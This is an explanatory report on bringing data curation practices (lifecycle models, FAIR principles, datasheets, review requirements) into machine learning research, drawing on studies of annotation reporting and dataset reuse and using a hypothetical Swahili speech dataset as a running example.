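# Making data curation a routine part of machine learning research: proposed norms and peer review standards

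## What data curation is and how machine learning papers are reviewed

Data curation is the work of managing data from the first plan to collect it until its withdrawal. Librarians and archivists developed the practice, which now also concerns machine learning, where programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most machine learning papers depend on collections of examples, yet reviewers have seldom had to check how these were made, described or kept. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) at the University of Toronto, who have translated curation concepts for machine learning, want curation to become a recognised part of the field, "including its norms and peer review standards". Proposals of this kind ask authors to document their data and provide evidence of curation when they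 publish.

A dataset is a collection of examples gathered for a purpose. Training data is the part used to produce a model, a program whose behaviour is learned from examples. A benchmark is a dataset with a task and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Annotation means adding labels to examples, usually by hand. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has been done to it since.

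A hypothetical dataset contains 5,000 short recordings of Swahili speech, which 12 paid annotators have transcribed. Their transcribing is the annotation. If a company uses the recordings to train a dictation program, they are training data. If researchers set aside 500 recordings and rank programs by how many words the programs get wrong, those 500 are a benchmark. The dataset's provenance includes where the team recorded each speaker and which annotator typed each transcript.

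### Curation as libraries and archives practise it

Data curators manage data throughout its life cycle, according to the definition that Bhardwaj and colleagues in Toronto take from the curation literature. Curators keep data intact and authentic, decide what is worth preserving, store it securely, give people access to it, and make sure it stays usable as technology changes. The group works from the Digital Curation Centre (DCC) model, which has eight sequential stages and which Higgins (2008) published in *The DCC Curation Lifecycle Model*. The DCC is in Edinburgh.

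| Stage | What it involves | The Swahili recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualise | Plan the data, including how to capture and store it | The team chooses two cities and writes a consent form that allows public release |
| Create or receive | Make the data or take it in from others, with metadata (structured information about it) | Each recording gets a date, a place and a speaker number on the day |
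| Appraise and select | Evaluate the data and choose what to keep for the long term | Of 6,200 recordings, the team keeps the 5,000 with a signed form and audible speech |
| Ingest | Transfer the data to an archive or other custodian | The team deposits audio and transcripts with a university repository |
| Preservation action | Clean and validate the data, and put it in sound file formats | Repository staff check that every transcript has a matching audio file |
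| Store | Keep the data securely, following relevant standards | The repository holds two copies, and keeps speakers' names apart from both |
| Access, use and reuse | Make sure that users can reach the data day to day | A researcher in Dar es Salaam accepts the licence and downloads the files |
| Transform | Create new data from the original | A linguist extracts every recorded question and publishes the subset |

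Some activities, such as describing the data and planning for its preservation, run alongside all eight stages. Higgins also lists three that curators do only when needed. They dispose of data they have not selected, for instance by securely destroying the 1,200 rejected recordings. They reappraise data that fails validation, and migrate files to a new format before software stops opening the old one.

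Much of the information that later users need exists only while someone is planning and collecting the data. For example, if nobody asks the Swahili speakers which dialect they speak, an archivist cannot add it later. The DCC therefore calls it a common misconception that researchers make data and archivists then look after it, though the model could give that impression.

Curation also takes more than following the stages in order. In *The craft and coordination of data curation*, Thomer, Akmon and colleagues (2022) studied the work at the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, a large social science archive that holds data from over 16,000 studies. They interviewed staff and read the tickets in which curators log their tasks. The archive had written standards for different levels of curation, but applying them took skill, judgement and a good deal of coordination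 that the standards left out. Thomer and colleagues also point out that users do not notice curation when curators do it well. Reviewers are in much the same position, and have to infer the care that went into a dataset from whatever its makers wrote down.

### The FAIR principles

Curators have a shared vocabulary for how easily strangers can get hold of data and use it. The FAIR principles grew out of a 2014 workshop in Leiden, and Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) first published them formally in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*. The letters stand for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *Biomedical Data Repository Concepts and Management Principles* gives a compact account of what each one requires:

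- Findable: the data and its metadata carry a permanent, unique identifier, and a searchable index lists them. The Swahili recordings would have a DOI, the kind of identifier that journals give to articles.
- Accessible: people and programs can retrieve the data, after logging in if necessary, and the metadata stays available even when the data has gone.
- Interoperable: the data and metadata use a formal vocabulary that others share. A standard code for Swahili lets a program combine these recordings with another collection.
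- Reusable: the data comes with a rich description, a clear licence and detailed provenance, and meets the standards of its field.

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, FAIR differs from similar efforts in its emphasis on machines. A program given an unfamiliar dataset should be able to determine what kind of data it is, whether it suits the task, and whether the licence and consent terms permit its use. This requires metadata that software can parse, since a program cannot rely on a paragraph in an appendix the way a person can.

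FAIR data need not be open. Medical recordings can score well even if they stay closed, as long as anyone can find a full description of them and the rules for requesting access. The principles are also deliberately loose. They do not require any particular technology and are not a standard, so two people can reasonably disagree about whether a dataset meets them. They also have little to do with the quality of the content, so a dataset of careless transcripts could have a DOI, a licence and impeccable metadata.

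### What machine learning authors call curation

Many machine learning authors use "data curation" to mean something else. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that it often just means collecting data. In work on language models, it usually means data filtering, which is choosing or cleaning training examples to improve a model. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), a paper on selecting web pages, describes data curation as three steps: remove junk and duplicates, score the quality of each document, then decide how much of each subject to include. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process under the heading "Web Data Curation", for a collection that began as 245 billion raw web pages.

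Filtering at this scale takes substantial technical work. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan describe a typical pipeline. They began with 184.9 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed exact copies, which left 41.4 billion. They then cut this to about 23 billion using a blacklist of spam and adult sites, a set of rules about features such as length and the share of symbols, and a model that scores writing quality. Removing near-duplicates left 6.4 billion, from which they drew their final corpus. To test it, they trained identical models on it and on four rival corpora. The model trained on their corpus averaged 48.07% across ten benchmarks, compared with 46.25% for the best rival.

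Filtering overlaps somewhat with an archivist's work. In Higgins's model, cleaning belongs to preservation action, and making a subset is a form of transformation. Li and colleagues also tracked which subjects each filter thinned out, as an archivist would want. But filtering is judged by whether it improves the model, which depends on the model, while a consent form or a licence keeps its value however large the model is. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, given a large enough model and enough training, an unfiltered pool of web text eventually produced better results than every filtered version in the comparison.

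An archive appraises data under a written policy, and Bhardwaj and colleagues list reasons for appraisal such as storage cost, ease of retrieval and the legality of keeping the data. They contrast this with many subfields of machine learning, where researchers try to collect as much data as possible and present the size of a dataset as a contribution in itself.

A team can therefore filter data expertly and still curate it badly. Suppose a less careful team had made the same 5,000 Swahili recordings, with two transcripts of each. The team drops the 900 recordings on which the annotators disagree, trains one speech recogniser on the full set and another on the rest, and shows on a separate test set that filtering reduces errors from 24 words in a hundred to 17. The experiment is sound, but most of the annotators came from Nairobi and struggled with coastal speech, so the filter removed mainly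 recordings of speakers from the coast. Nobody can discover this, because the team never noted where the speakers lived. The files sit on a student's web page without a licence. When a speaker asks the team to delete her voice, no one can tell which files are hers, and a year after the student graduates the page disappears. The paper's error rates are still correct, and a reviewer who looked only at the experiment would have had good reason to recommend acceptance.

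### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers on a fixed timetable. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the leading conferences. It has a main track for general research and, since 2021, a separate track for datasets. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the review procedure, and the dataset track follows the same process and calendar.

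Authors had to submit by 6 May 2026. The main text can be up to nine pages long, followed by references, optional appendices and a required checklist of questions about the authors' work. Data and code can go in a separate file. Review is normally double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Organisers can desk-reject a paper, meaning they reject it without full review, if it exceeds the page limit or reveals the authors' identity, for example.

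The remaining papers go to reviewers, other researchers who bid for the papers they would like to read. In 2026 they had about four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June. Reviewers write an assessment, grade the paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give an overall score from 1 to 6. The main track's form has no score specifically for data. NeurIPS also tells reviewers they need not read the supplementary material, where a long account of a dataset is likely to end up.

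An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, checks the reviews and writes a first summary of what the authors need to address. Authors received the reviews and summary on 22 July and had five days to write a rebuttal, in which they could answer criticisms and report new results but could not submit a revised paper. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper for a week, and the discussion continues for another week without the authors. The area chair recommends a decision, which more senior chairs check. Authors heard the outcome on 24 September.

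Ethics review runs alongside the main review. Any reviewer or area chair can flag a paper that may breach the conference's code of ethics, and specialist reviewers then comment on that question alone. They cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs, who run the whole process, can do so in extreme cases. Once a paper is accepted, its authors prepare the camera-ready version, which the conference publishes, and are expected to revise it in light of the reviews.

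### Where a data requirement can act

A requirement about data can apply to the author before submission, the file at submission, the reviewer, or the final version. What people can still fix and what they can check differ at each of these stages.

The code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook guides authors before they submit a paper, so it can change how they collect data, which no later rule can do. Under the code, authors who collect data about real people should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not, and should pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly wage. However, nobody from the conference observes the data collection, and the organisers learn about it only from the authors, months afterwards.

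Organisers can enforce curation requirements at submission by refusing papers that don't meet them. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers for the dataset track requires authors to host new datasets where reviewers can access them without a personal request to the authors, and to supply a metadata file in a set format. Failure to comply can lead to desk rejection. The main track encourages permanent identifiers, standard metadata and long-term repositories, but does not require them. Software can do much of this checking, so it takes little effort per paper and treats everyone alike. It can check that a link opens and that the licence field contains text, but not whether the 5,000 speakers agreed to that licence.

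A person has to judge the substance. The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines ask dataset-track reviewers to start from an automated report on the metadata and then decide for themselves whether the authors have adequately described limitations, known biases and sensitive information. A reviewer who knows Swahili might well ask about the coast, but most reviewers would not, and all of them are short of time. Authors can clarify an unclear entry during the rebuttal, while under the guidelines reviewers refer serious omissions to the area chair.

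Requirements that authors can reasonably postpone can wait until the final version. On the dataset track, the data must be public by the camera-ready deadline, so a team can keep its recordings private while the paper might still be rejected. The reviewers have finished by then, so someone else has to confirm that the public files match the ones they saw. After publication, NeurIPS has one severe sanction, which is to revoke a paper's published status for a breach of its code of ethics. It has no measure suited to the ordinary problems of an ageing dataset. Data must be stored, kept accessible and migrated for years after the conference ends, and peer review can at most ask for arrangements in advance, such as a deposit with a repository that commits to keeping the files.

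## How datasets are valued, reported and reused without requirements

The case for data requirements rests largely on studies of what researchers do without them. Most were published between 2019 and 2022, and some have since had larger or more recent follow-ups. The studies cover how much credit researchers get for data work, what papers report about annotation, how often researchers reuse the same few datasets, and what happens to licences and withdrawn data.

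### Credit for data work

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), by Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google, reports interviews with 53 people who build AI systems for fields such as healthcare, farming and wildlife conservation. They were based in, or worked mainly on projects in, India (23), the United States (16) and East and West Africa (14). Interviewees said that new models brought publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded. Their courses had used small, clean datasets and had not prepared them for data work, though 74% of them had to collect data from scratch.

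The study focuses on data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes growing trouble later in a project. For example, some teams trained models on spotless images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when images had specks of dust on them. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more. The worst cascades took two or three years to discover.

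Poor documentation had set off a cascade for 11 of the 53 interviewees (20.8%). One robotics team lost four months of medical data because metadata was missing and collaborators had changed the data's structure without understanding the context. An aquaculture team saved a large dataset because someone had written down the time of a lunch break. Poor documentation was the least common of the four causes that Sambasivan and colleagues identified, after the messiness of the physical world (54.7%), too little knowledge of the field in question (43.4%) and conflicting rewards (32.1%). It is also the only one that a documentation requirement directly addresses. A requirement might help with some of the others, for instance if a question about who checked the labels prompts a team to bring in a doctor, but it won't prevent physical problems such as a dirty lens.

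These percentages are shares of interviewees who described a problem, not failure rates for projects. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and chose high-stakes fields, where ready-made data is scarce. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how practitioners see their incentives, but weaker evidence of how often those incentives spoil a dataset.

Sambasivan and colleagues recommend that papers on AI techniques be required to disclose documentation, provenance and ethics, and that employers count data work in promotions. These changes would mainly reward researchers and engineers, but much of the data came from nurses, patrollers and farmers, who collected it on top of their usual work. One health worker in India lost interest because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month however good the data was, and credit at a conference would not have changed that.

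Reviewers can reinforce the low status of data work. *A quest through interconnected datasets* (Liem, Taşcılar and Demetriou, 2024) gives two examples from public reviews. NeurIPS rejected an early version of a study of the values in machine learning papers as "not surprising or deep", and reviewers complained that an analysis of ImageNet, a famous image collection, proposed no new idea or method. Two cases are weak evidence about reviewers in general. Dataset papers can also be published in more places than at the time of the interviews, including the NeurIPS dataset track and a dedicated journal.

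### What papers report about annotation

R. Stuart Geiger led two studies of what authors report about human annotation. In the first, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), five students independently read 164 papers, mostly preprints, on machine learning with Twitter data. The team discussed every disagreement and later re-examined all the answers. In 74 of the papers, researchers had obtained new labels from people. Of these, 24% did not report who the annotators were and 45% did not report how many there were. Eleven used crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, and none of the eleven mentioned pay. Only eight of the 74 linked to the labelled data.

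The team also scored each paper by dividing the number of questions it answered by the number that applied to it. Six questions applied to every paper with new labels: who the annotators were, how many there were, what training they had, what instructions they were given, whether several of them examined the same item, and where to find the data. Others, such as the one about crowdworkers' pay, depended on the method. Suppose the paper on the Swahili recordings says only that 12 university students transcribed them. It answers two of the six questions and scores 0.33. The average score in the study was 0.44.

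Papers about Twitter might have been unusual, so *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) examined a random sample of 200 papers from across the sciences and humanities, published from 2013 to 2018. Of these, 45 involved new human labels. With a slightly longer list of questions, the average score was 0.47, close to the earlier result. Journal articles averaged 0.53 and conference papers 0.31. The researchers suggest that conference papers may report less because they are shorter and have only one round of review, though the sample included just 12 of them.

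*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a much larger study by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The papers appeared between 2018 and 2025 at venues linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details of each task. To test it, the researchers annotated 41 other papers by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working separately matched each other (79.2%).

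| Share that reported | *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* | Geiger and colleagues | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators were or how the authors recruited them | 76% | 58% | 90% |
| Training | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| Instructions with definitions or examples (third study: released guidelines) | 43% | 47% | 34% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, since the first two studies count papers and the third counts annotation tasks, but in each study fewer than one in five papers or tasks included a description of any annotator training. In the ACL papers, authors gave the annotators' language proficiency for only 24% of tasks, though readers would want to know it for a task like Swahili transcription. These rates may be too high, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation". Authors who mention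 annotation in a title or abstract probably describe it better than most.

Reporting in the ACL papers improved over the period, but more slowly after 2022, when the venues introduced a checklist for authors. Authors gave more detail when they were building a dataset than when they used annotators to judge a model's output, even though such judgements often support a paper's main claim.

*Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications* (Lupşa, 2025), a smaller study written as a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied an extended version of Geiger's questions to 60 datasets used in highly cited NeurIPS papers. Details of annotator training were missing for 48% of the datasets, and 43% lacked any measure of agreement between annotators. Nine of the 20 leading datasets in papers published since 2010 were not public at all, compared with two of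 the 20 leading datasets in papers published since 2023.

All these studies show poor reporting. It is harder to tell whether the annotation work was also poor, because the researchers read papers and did not watch annotators or check their labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that a practice may have taken place even if the paper omits it. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the fields with the best habits could even report the least, if those habits are too routine to mention. In Lupşa's sample, 28 dataset papers described no annotator training, but 20 of them did mention written guidelines for annotators.

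None of the studies tested whether fuller reporting leads to better data or better models. It could if a question about training prompts a team to train its annotators, or if a reviewer notices a flaw while the team can still fix it. But a team can also thoroughly describe a bad dataset. Suppose the careless Swahili team had reported that most of its annotators came from Nairobi and had no training. The paper would score higher, but the transcripts would contain the same errors. Readers would at least have reason to distrust the coastal recordings, though better transcripts would help them more. To test whether required documentation improves data, someone would have to compare the errors in datasets from teams that had to document their data with those in similar datasets from teams that did not.

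### Reuse of a few datasets

Many researchers never make a dataset. In the second of Geiger's studies, 58 of the 103 papers that relied on human labels used only labels that already existed. A rule that covers only new datasets would not apply to these papers.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster measured how narrow this reuse is. The paper won a best paper award in the first year of the NeurIPS dataset track, and Koch described the work in a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*. The team used Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used, to study about 130 task communities (groups of researchers working on the same problem) across tens of thousands of papers.

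The team tracked concentration with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 when every dataset gets equal use and approaches 1 when one dataset gets nearly all of it. Suppose a community has used ten datasets a total of 100 times. The coefficient is 0 if each dataset accounts for ten uses, and 0.81 if one accounts for 91 and the others for one each.

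Koch and colleagues found that many research communities relied on a few datasets, and that this concentration had increased since 2015. Communities created datasets for their own tasks, but their papers tended to use datasets made for other tasks. Researchers in natural language processing created more of their own datasets than those in computer vision and used fewer from other tasks. Datasets created by about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all dataset use.

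Reusing datasets lets readers compare two methods without repeating either experiment. It also saves money, since good datasets can cost millions of dollars to make. Koch also suggested that authors may need a widely recognised dataset for others to take their results seriously, even if a less known one suits the problem better. But a community may get very good at one narrow sample of the world and mistake this for general progress. Koch said the study had not tested whether this was happening, though it did show how exposed the field would be if a popular dataset turned out to be flawed.

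Some longer-lived datasets have such flaws. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Iris, a small table of flower measurements that researchers have used for decades to test classification methods. Several versions circulated with different measurements for three of the flowers, so published accuracy figures may not be comparable. A clear version number would have prevented the confusion.

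Their other example is a set of customer records from a German bank, in which eight variables, including housing, had wrong or jumbled descriptions. In 2019, a researcher who had traced the original papers published a corrected version, but the faulty 1994 version has still been widely used. The errors don't affect a model that only predicts who will repay a loan, because it uses the codes and not their descriptions. But anyone using the data to learn whether tenants are worse risks than homeowners could get the answer backwards. Better documentation would have corrected such conclusions without changing the model.

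It can also be hard to find out where a popular dataset came from. Liem and colleagues tried to trace every dataset behind the five most cited papers of 2021 and 2022 at ICASSP, a leading conference on speech and signal processing. They had planned an ordinary literature review, but the papers contained too little information, so they followed references, searched websites and wrote to the datasets' creators, who rarely answered. One exception was Keith Ito, who had built a well-known dataset from one woman's audiobook recordings and replied promptly.

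One of the five papers tested a speech toolkit on a long list of datasets, including 25 for speech recognition. Several of the datasets were related. For example, three derived from a single 1991 collection of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud. The results are therefore less independent than the number of datasets suggests, and a reader would not learn this from the paper. Five papers are too few for an estimate of the whole field, but they were the ones other researchers relied on most.

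### Licences and withdrawn datasets

A licence sets out who may use a dataset and for what. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Longjohn and colleagues cite its finding that 69% had an "unspecified" licence on Hugging Face, a website where many researchers download data. Some of these datasets may have had a licence that the uploader failed to copy, but for someone deciding whether to use the data, the effect is much the same as having no licence. Even a correct licence can leave a user unsure, because lawyers have not settled whether a model counts as a "derivative work" of its training data.

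Papers are even less informative about independent ethical review. In a survey that Longjohn and colleagues cite, only five of 100 papers introducing datasets with human subjects mentioned approval from an ethics board or equivalent. As with annotation, some of the other 95 may have had approval and not mentioned it.

Creators sometimes withdraw a dataset, for example because it contains people's faces without their consent. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. The creators of two of them, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had taken them down, but researchers kept using copies, along with datasets and models derived from the originals. A documentation form filled in at publication cannot anticipate all of this. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan therefore called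 for stewardship throughout a dataset's life, with responsibilities shared among its creators, the people who use it and the conferences that publish papers.

Sasha Luccioni and colleagues proposed a more specific procedure in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022). Deprecating a dataset means declaring that people should stop using it. Longjohn and colleagues report that three of the six withdrawals Luccioni's team studied came with no explanation. Under the proposal, a dataset's creators would publish the reasons and the risks, a timetable, a way to appeal, and instructions for people who already have copies. A central repository would record the withdrawal, and venues would check whether new papers used deprecated data.

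If the Swahili team had to withdraw its recordings, the permanent identifier would lead to a notice instead of the files, and a conference could question a paper that still used them. This would influence researchers who want to publish, but would have little effect on a company that had already trained a dictation program on the recordings. Nobody can recall every copy, but a public notice would make it difficult for people still using the recordings to claim they didn't know about the withdrawal.

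### The comparison with archives

In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued that machine learning researchers who collect photographs, speech, text and other data on people and culture should learn from archives, which have collected human records for centuries. Machine learning researchers often take whatever data they can easily get, whereas archivists decide what they want and then look for it. Jo and Gebru suggested what machine learning could borrow from the way archives deal with consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy.

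Jo and Gebru suggested giving each dataset a mission statement that specifies whom or what it is meant to represent. If the Swahili team had stated that it aimed to cover speech from both Nairobi and the coast, anyone could have checked the recordings against this aim, and the loss of the coastal speakers would have counted as a failure. Jo and Gebru also recommended records of what a team adds and rejects, supervision by several people, consortia that share the costs, and codes of ethics with a procedure for violations. They wanted data collection to become a full-time profession.

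Of these, the curation profession is the hardest to copy. An archive employs people whose job is curation, and Thomer and colleagues found that even they cannot simply follow written standards. A conference relies on volunteer reviewers who have only a few weeks. Dataset authors are usually researchers who will move on to another project, and they keep the credit for the paper whether or not anyone maintains the files.

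Archives can also take in material slowly. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 5,000 Swahili recordings could appraise them all in about five months. Appraising the 6.4 billion web documents that Li and colleagues had left after removing near-duplicates would take one person about 53,000 working years, even at one minute each. Nobody will appraise such a collection item by item, but a team could still write a policy for choosing sources and record what it excluded.

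The analogy with archives therefore suits a small, deliberately collected dataset far better than a crawl of the web. Archives are also an imperfect model, since many have neglected people with little power, which is partly why some communities set up their own. The easiest practices to borrow are the written ones. A mission statement takes an afternoon, and a log of rejected recordings takes little work if someone starts it on the first day.

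A venue could rely on repositories for the work that needs trained staff, but many do not provide it. Longjohn and colleagues note that several popular ones, including Zenodo, see their role as providing infrastructure and do not review data. Single-discipline repositories often have experts who can review data. General repositories could send datasets to outside specialists, such as those of the Data Curation Network, if someone paid for their time.

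## Documentation templates that authors fill in

A documentation template is a list of questions or headings that a dataset's creators fill in to describe their own work, so it needs no trained staff. Researchers proposed three of the best-known templates in 2018, and several later ones adapt them to a particular kind of data or to readers with little time.

### The main templates

Manufacturers of electronic components supply each one with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset have one too. Its template has around 50 open questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The dataset's creators should read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still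 change their plans, and then answer each group at the relevant stage of the work.

Gebru and colleagues wanted the questions to make creators think about their assumptions and possible harms, and the answers to help other people decide whether the dataset suits their task. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and tested them with product teams at two technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. After lawyers commented, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. Creators have to describe how people can withdraw their consent, for example, rather than judge whether the dataset complies with privacy law.

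Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language data, where results may depend heavily on who is speaking and who is labelling. Sarah Holland and colleagues modelled the dataset nutrition label on food packaging. It lists a dataset's "ingredients", and its second version adds alerts about licence restrictions and possible harms (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*). Google's data card began as a lightweight datasheet, and the company released an early data card with Open Images, a large image collection.

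| Template | Who fills it in, and when | What it covers | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The creators, from before collection until release | The dataset's whole life, from motivation to maintenance | The creators themselves and possible users |
| Data statement | The creators of language data, when they publish it | Language variety, speakers, annotators, likely biases | Researchers asking whether results will hold for other speakers |
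| Nutrition label | The creators, once the data exists | Sources, anomalies, intended uses, alerts | Data scientists choosing between datasets |
| Data card | The creators, on release | A shorter selection of what a datasheet covers | Users who want an overview |

General questions can miss what matters most in a particular field. In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) reviewed 220 speech datasets and 178 studies, and wrote extra questions for speech. Creators state how many hours they recorded and how many they released, how they defined each dialect, whether speakers switch between languages, and whether there is background noise. They also report whether speakers agreed to the release of personal details, such as a disability. The Swahili team would have to explain why it left out 1,200 recordings and state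 whether it had marked the places where speakers switched to English.

### A datasheet for the Swahili recordings

Suppose the team recorded in Nairobi and Mombasa. The table shows six of the datasheet questions in shortened form, each with two answers the team might give.

| Question | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you create the dataset? | To support research on Swahili speech recognition. | To train and test dictation programs on unscripted Swahili from Nairobi and Mombasa. |
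| Is it a representative sample? | It covers a diverse range of speakers. | No. It has 3,600 recordings from Nairobi and 1,400 from Mombasa. We rejected a third of the Mombasa recordings, mostly because of market noise, but only about an eighth of those from Nairobi. |
| Does it contain errors? | There may be minor transcription errors. | Yes. A second annotator checked 250 transcripts from each city, and corrected 6 words in a hundred for Nairobi and 15 for Mombasa. |
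| Who worked on it, and what did you pay them? | Twelve annotators, who received fair pay. | Twelve students transcribed the recordings for 500 Kenyan shillings an hour. Nine grew up in Nairobi and three in Mombasa. |
| Can people withdraw their consent? | All speakers gave consent. | Yes. Speakers can send the repository the number on their consent form, and we will leave them out of the next version. We cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. |
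| Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | No. | Do not use it to identify speakers, which the consent form rules out. Do not treat results as typical of rural Swahili, which we did not record. |

A program that looks for empty fields would accept every weak answer, including the one about consent, which answers a different question. The useful answers took more work, though they are not much longer. The team could give error rates only because it had paid someone to check 500 transcripts, and could describe the rejected recordings only because it had kept a log. A team has to read the questions at the start to plan for this work.

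A template also cannot make people tell the truth. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. But specific answers are easier to check. A sceptical reader could transcribe 50 of the Mombasa recordings and compare the results, but could not test a claim of "fair pay" without a figure.

Unless reviewers give credit for candour, they may also judge careful authors more harshly than vague ones. A reviewer would learn from the useful answers that the Mombasa transcripts have more than twice as many errors as the Nairobi ones, but would find little to criticise in the weak answers.

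### What readers do with a good datasheet

A small experiment suggests that a good datasheet can change what engineers notice. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine learning engineers 171 photographs of faces and a fictional assignment to build software that would recognise repeat offenders on a jewellery chain's security cameras and detect suspicious behaviour. About 89% of the photographs appeared to show white people, and 71% appeared to show men. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 engineers chosen at random, then asked all 23 to think aloud for about 25 minutes while planning the work.

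Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven first raised one while reading the datasheet. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of datasheets about 15% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The engineers' comments along the way are just as informative. One skimmed the datasheet and joked about not caring, until a question asked whether anyone had analysed the dataset's effect on the people in it. Nobody had, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Even a short answer can help if it admits that something has not been done.

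In interviews afterwards, all of the engineers who had worked without a datasheet could name at least one ethical problem, though five did so only when Boyd asked about ethics directly. They seem to have known about such problems but needed a reason to bring them up. Boyd therefore suggests that asking engineers about ethics might achieve some of the same effect with much less effort. But engineers could learn from the datasheet, and not from a general question, that the people in the photographs might never have agreed to their use.

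Boyd wrote the datasheet for the experiment and openly acknowledged in it that the images were mostly of white men. The experiment therefore tested how engineers respond to a complete and candid datasheet, but not whether dataset creators would write one.

### What creators write

In 2020, Heger and colleagues gave 14 practitioners at a large technology company the datasheet questions and asked them to document a dataset from their recent work. Only one of the 11 datasheets they analysed had consistently detailed answers. Most participants answered the first part of a question and ignored the request for details. For example, when asked whether older versions would remain available, and how, many wrote little more than "Yes". Five gave some form of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for.

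"Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one practitioner told the interviewers. Participants mostly thought about whether they had permission to use a dataset, and less about what might go wrong if they used it. When they didn't know an answer, they often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague to confirm something. Often no single person could have answered every question, because the people who gathered the data knew little about how others later labelled it, and those who trained models on it knew little about how it was collected. The Swahili team would have the same difficulty if its fieldworkers had handled consent and an engineer had chosen the test recordings.

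The exercise was harder than the one Gebru and colleagues intended. Participants received all 51 questions in a single document, after their datasets already existed, and 10 of the 14 chose data that kept changing, which the template was not designed for. Almost all the datasets were for internal use. The two researchers who were preparing a public dataset liked the questions about maintenance, which most of the other participants considered irrelevant. Researchers who publish datasets may therefore be more willing to answer the questions, but two people are too few to establish this.

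Hugging Face suggests a template for dataset cards, the pages that introduce each dataset on the site, but uploaders can ignore it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets that were on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with anything on it, although these datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Of the datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five suggested sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

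The difference does not show that cards increase downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but people also have more reason to improve a card that many others will read. Even completed sections can say very little. In the top 100 cards, only 2.1% of the text was in the section on social impact, biases and limitations, compared with 36.2% in the general description. Yang and colleagues also asked five people to rate 150 cards. Even the best-rated aspect, the description of the dataset, averaged 2.92 out of 5, and guidance on how to use the data averaged 1.14.

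*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared selected datasets from several repositories and found that very few documented more than half of the information it looked for. Hugging Face had the highest average completeness and the UCI repository, which is much older, had the lowest, though the differences were small.

Papers about datasets seem to cover more, at least for popular ones. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) examined 602 papers, mainly about datasets with many downloads on Hugging Face. They looked for 30 fields from Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing machine learning datasets. The average paper contained information for 19.2 of them. More than 90% of papers described uses and limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the data collection period. For 500 of the papers, these counts rely on a language model's output,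 which nobody checked. A mention of limitations can also be as slight as "There may be minor transcription errors."

### Drafts written by language models

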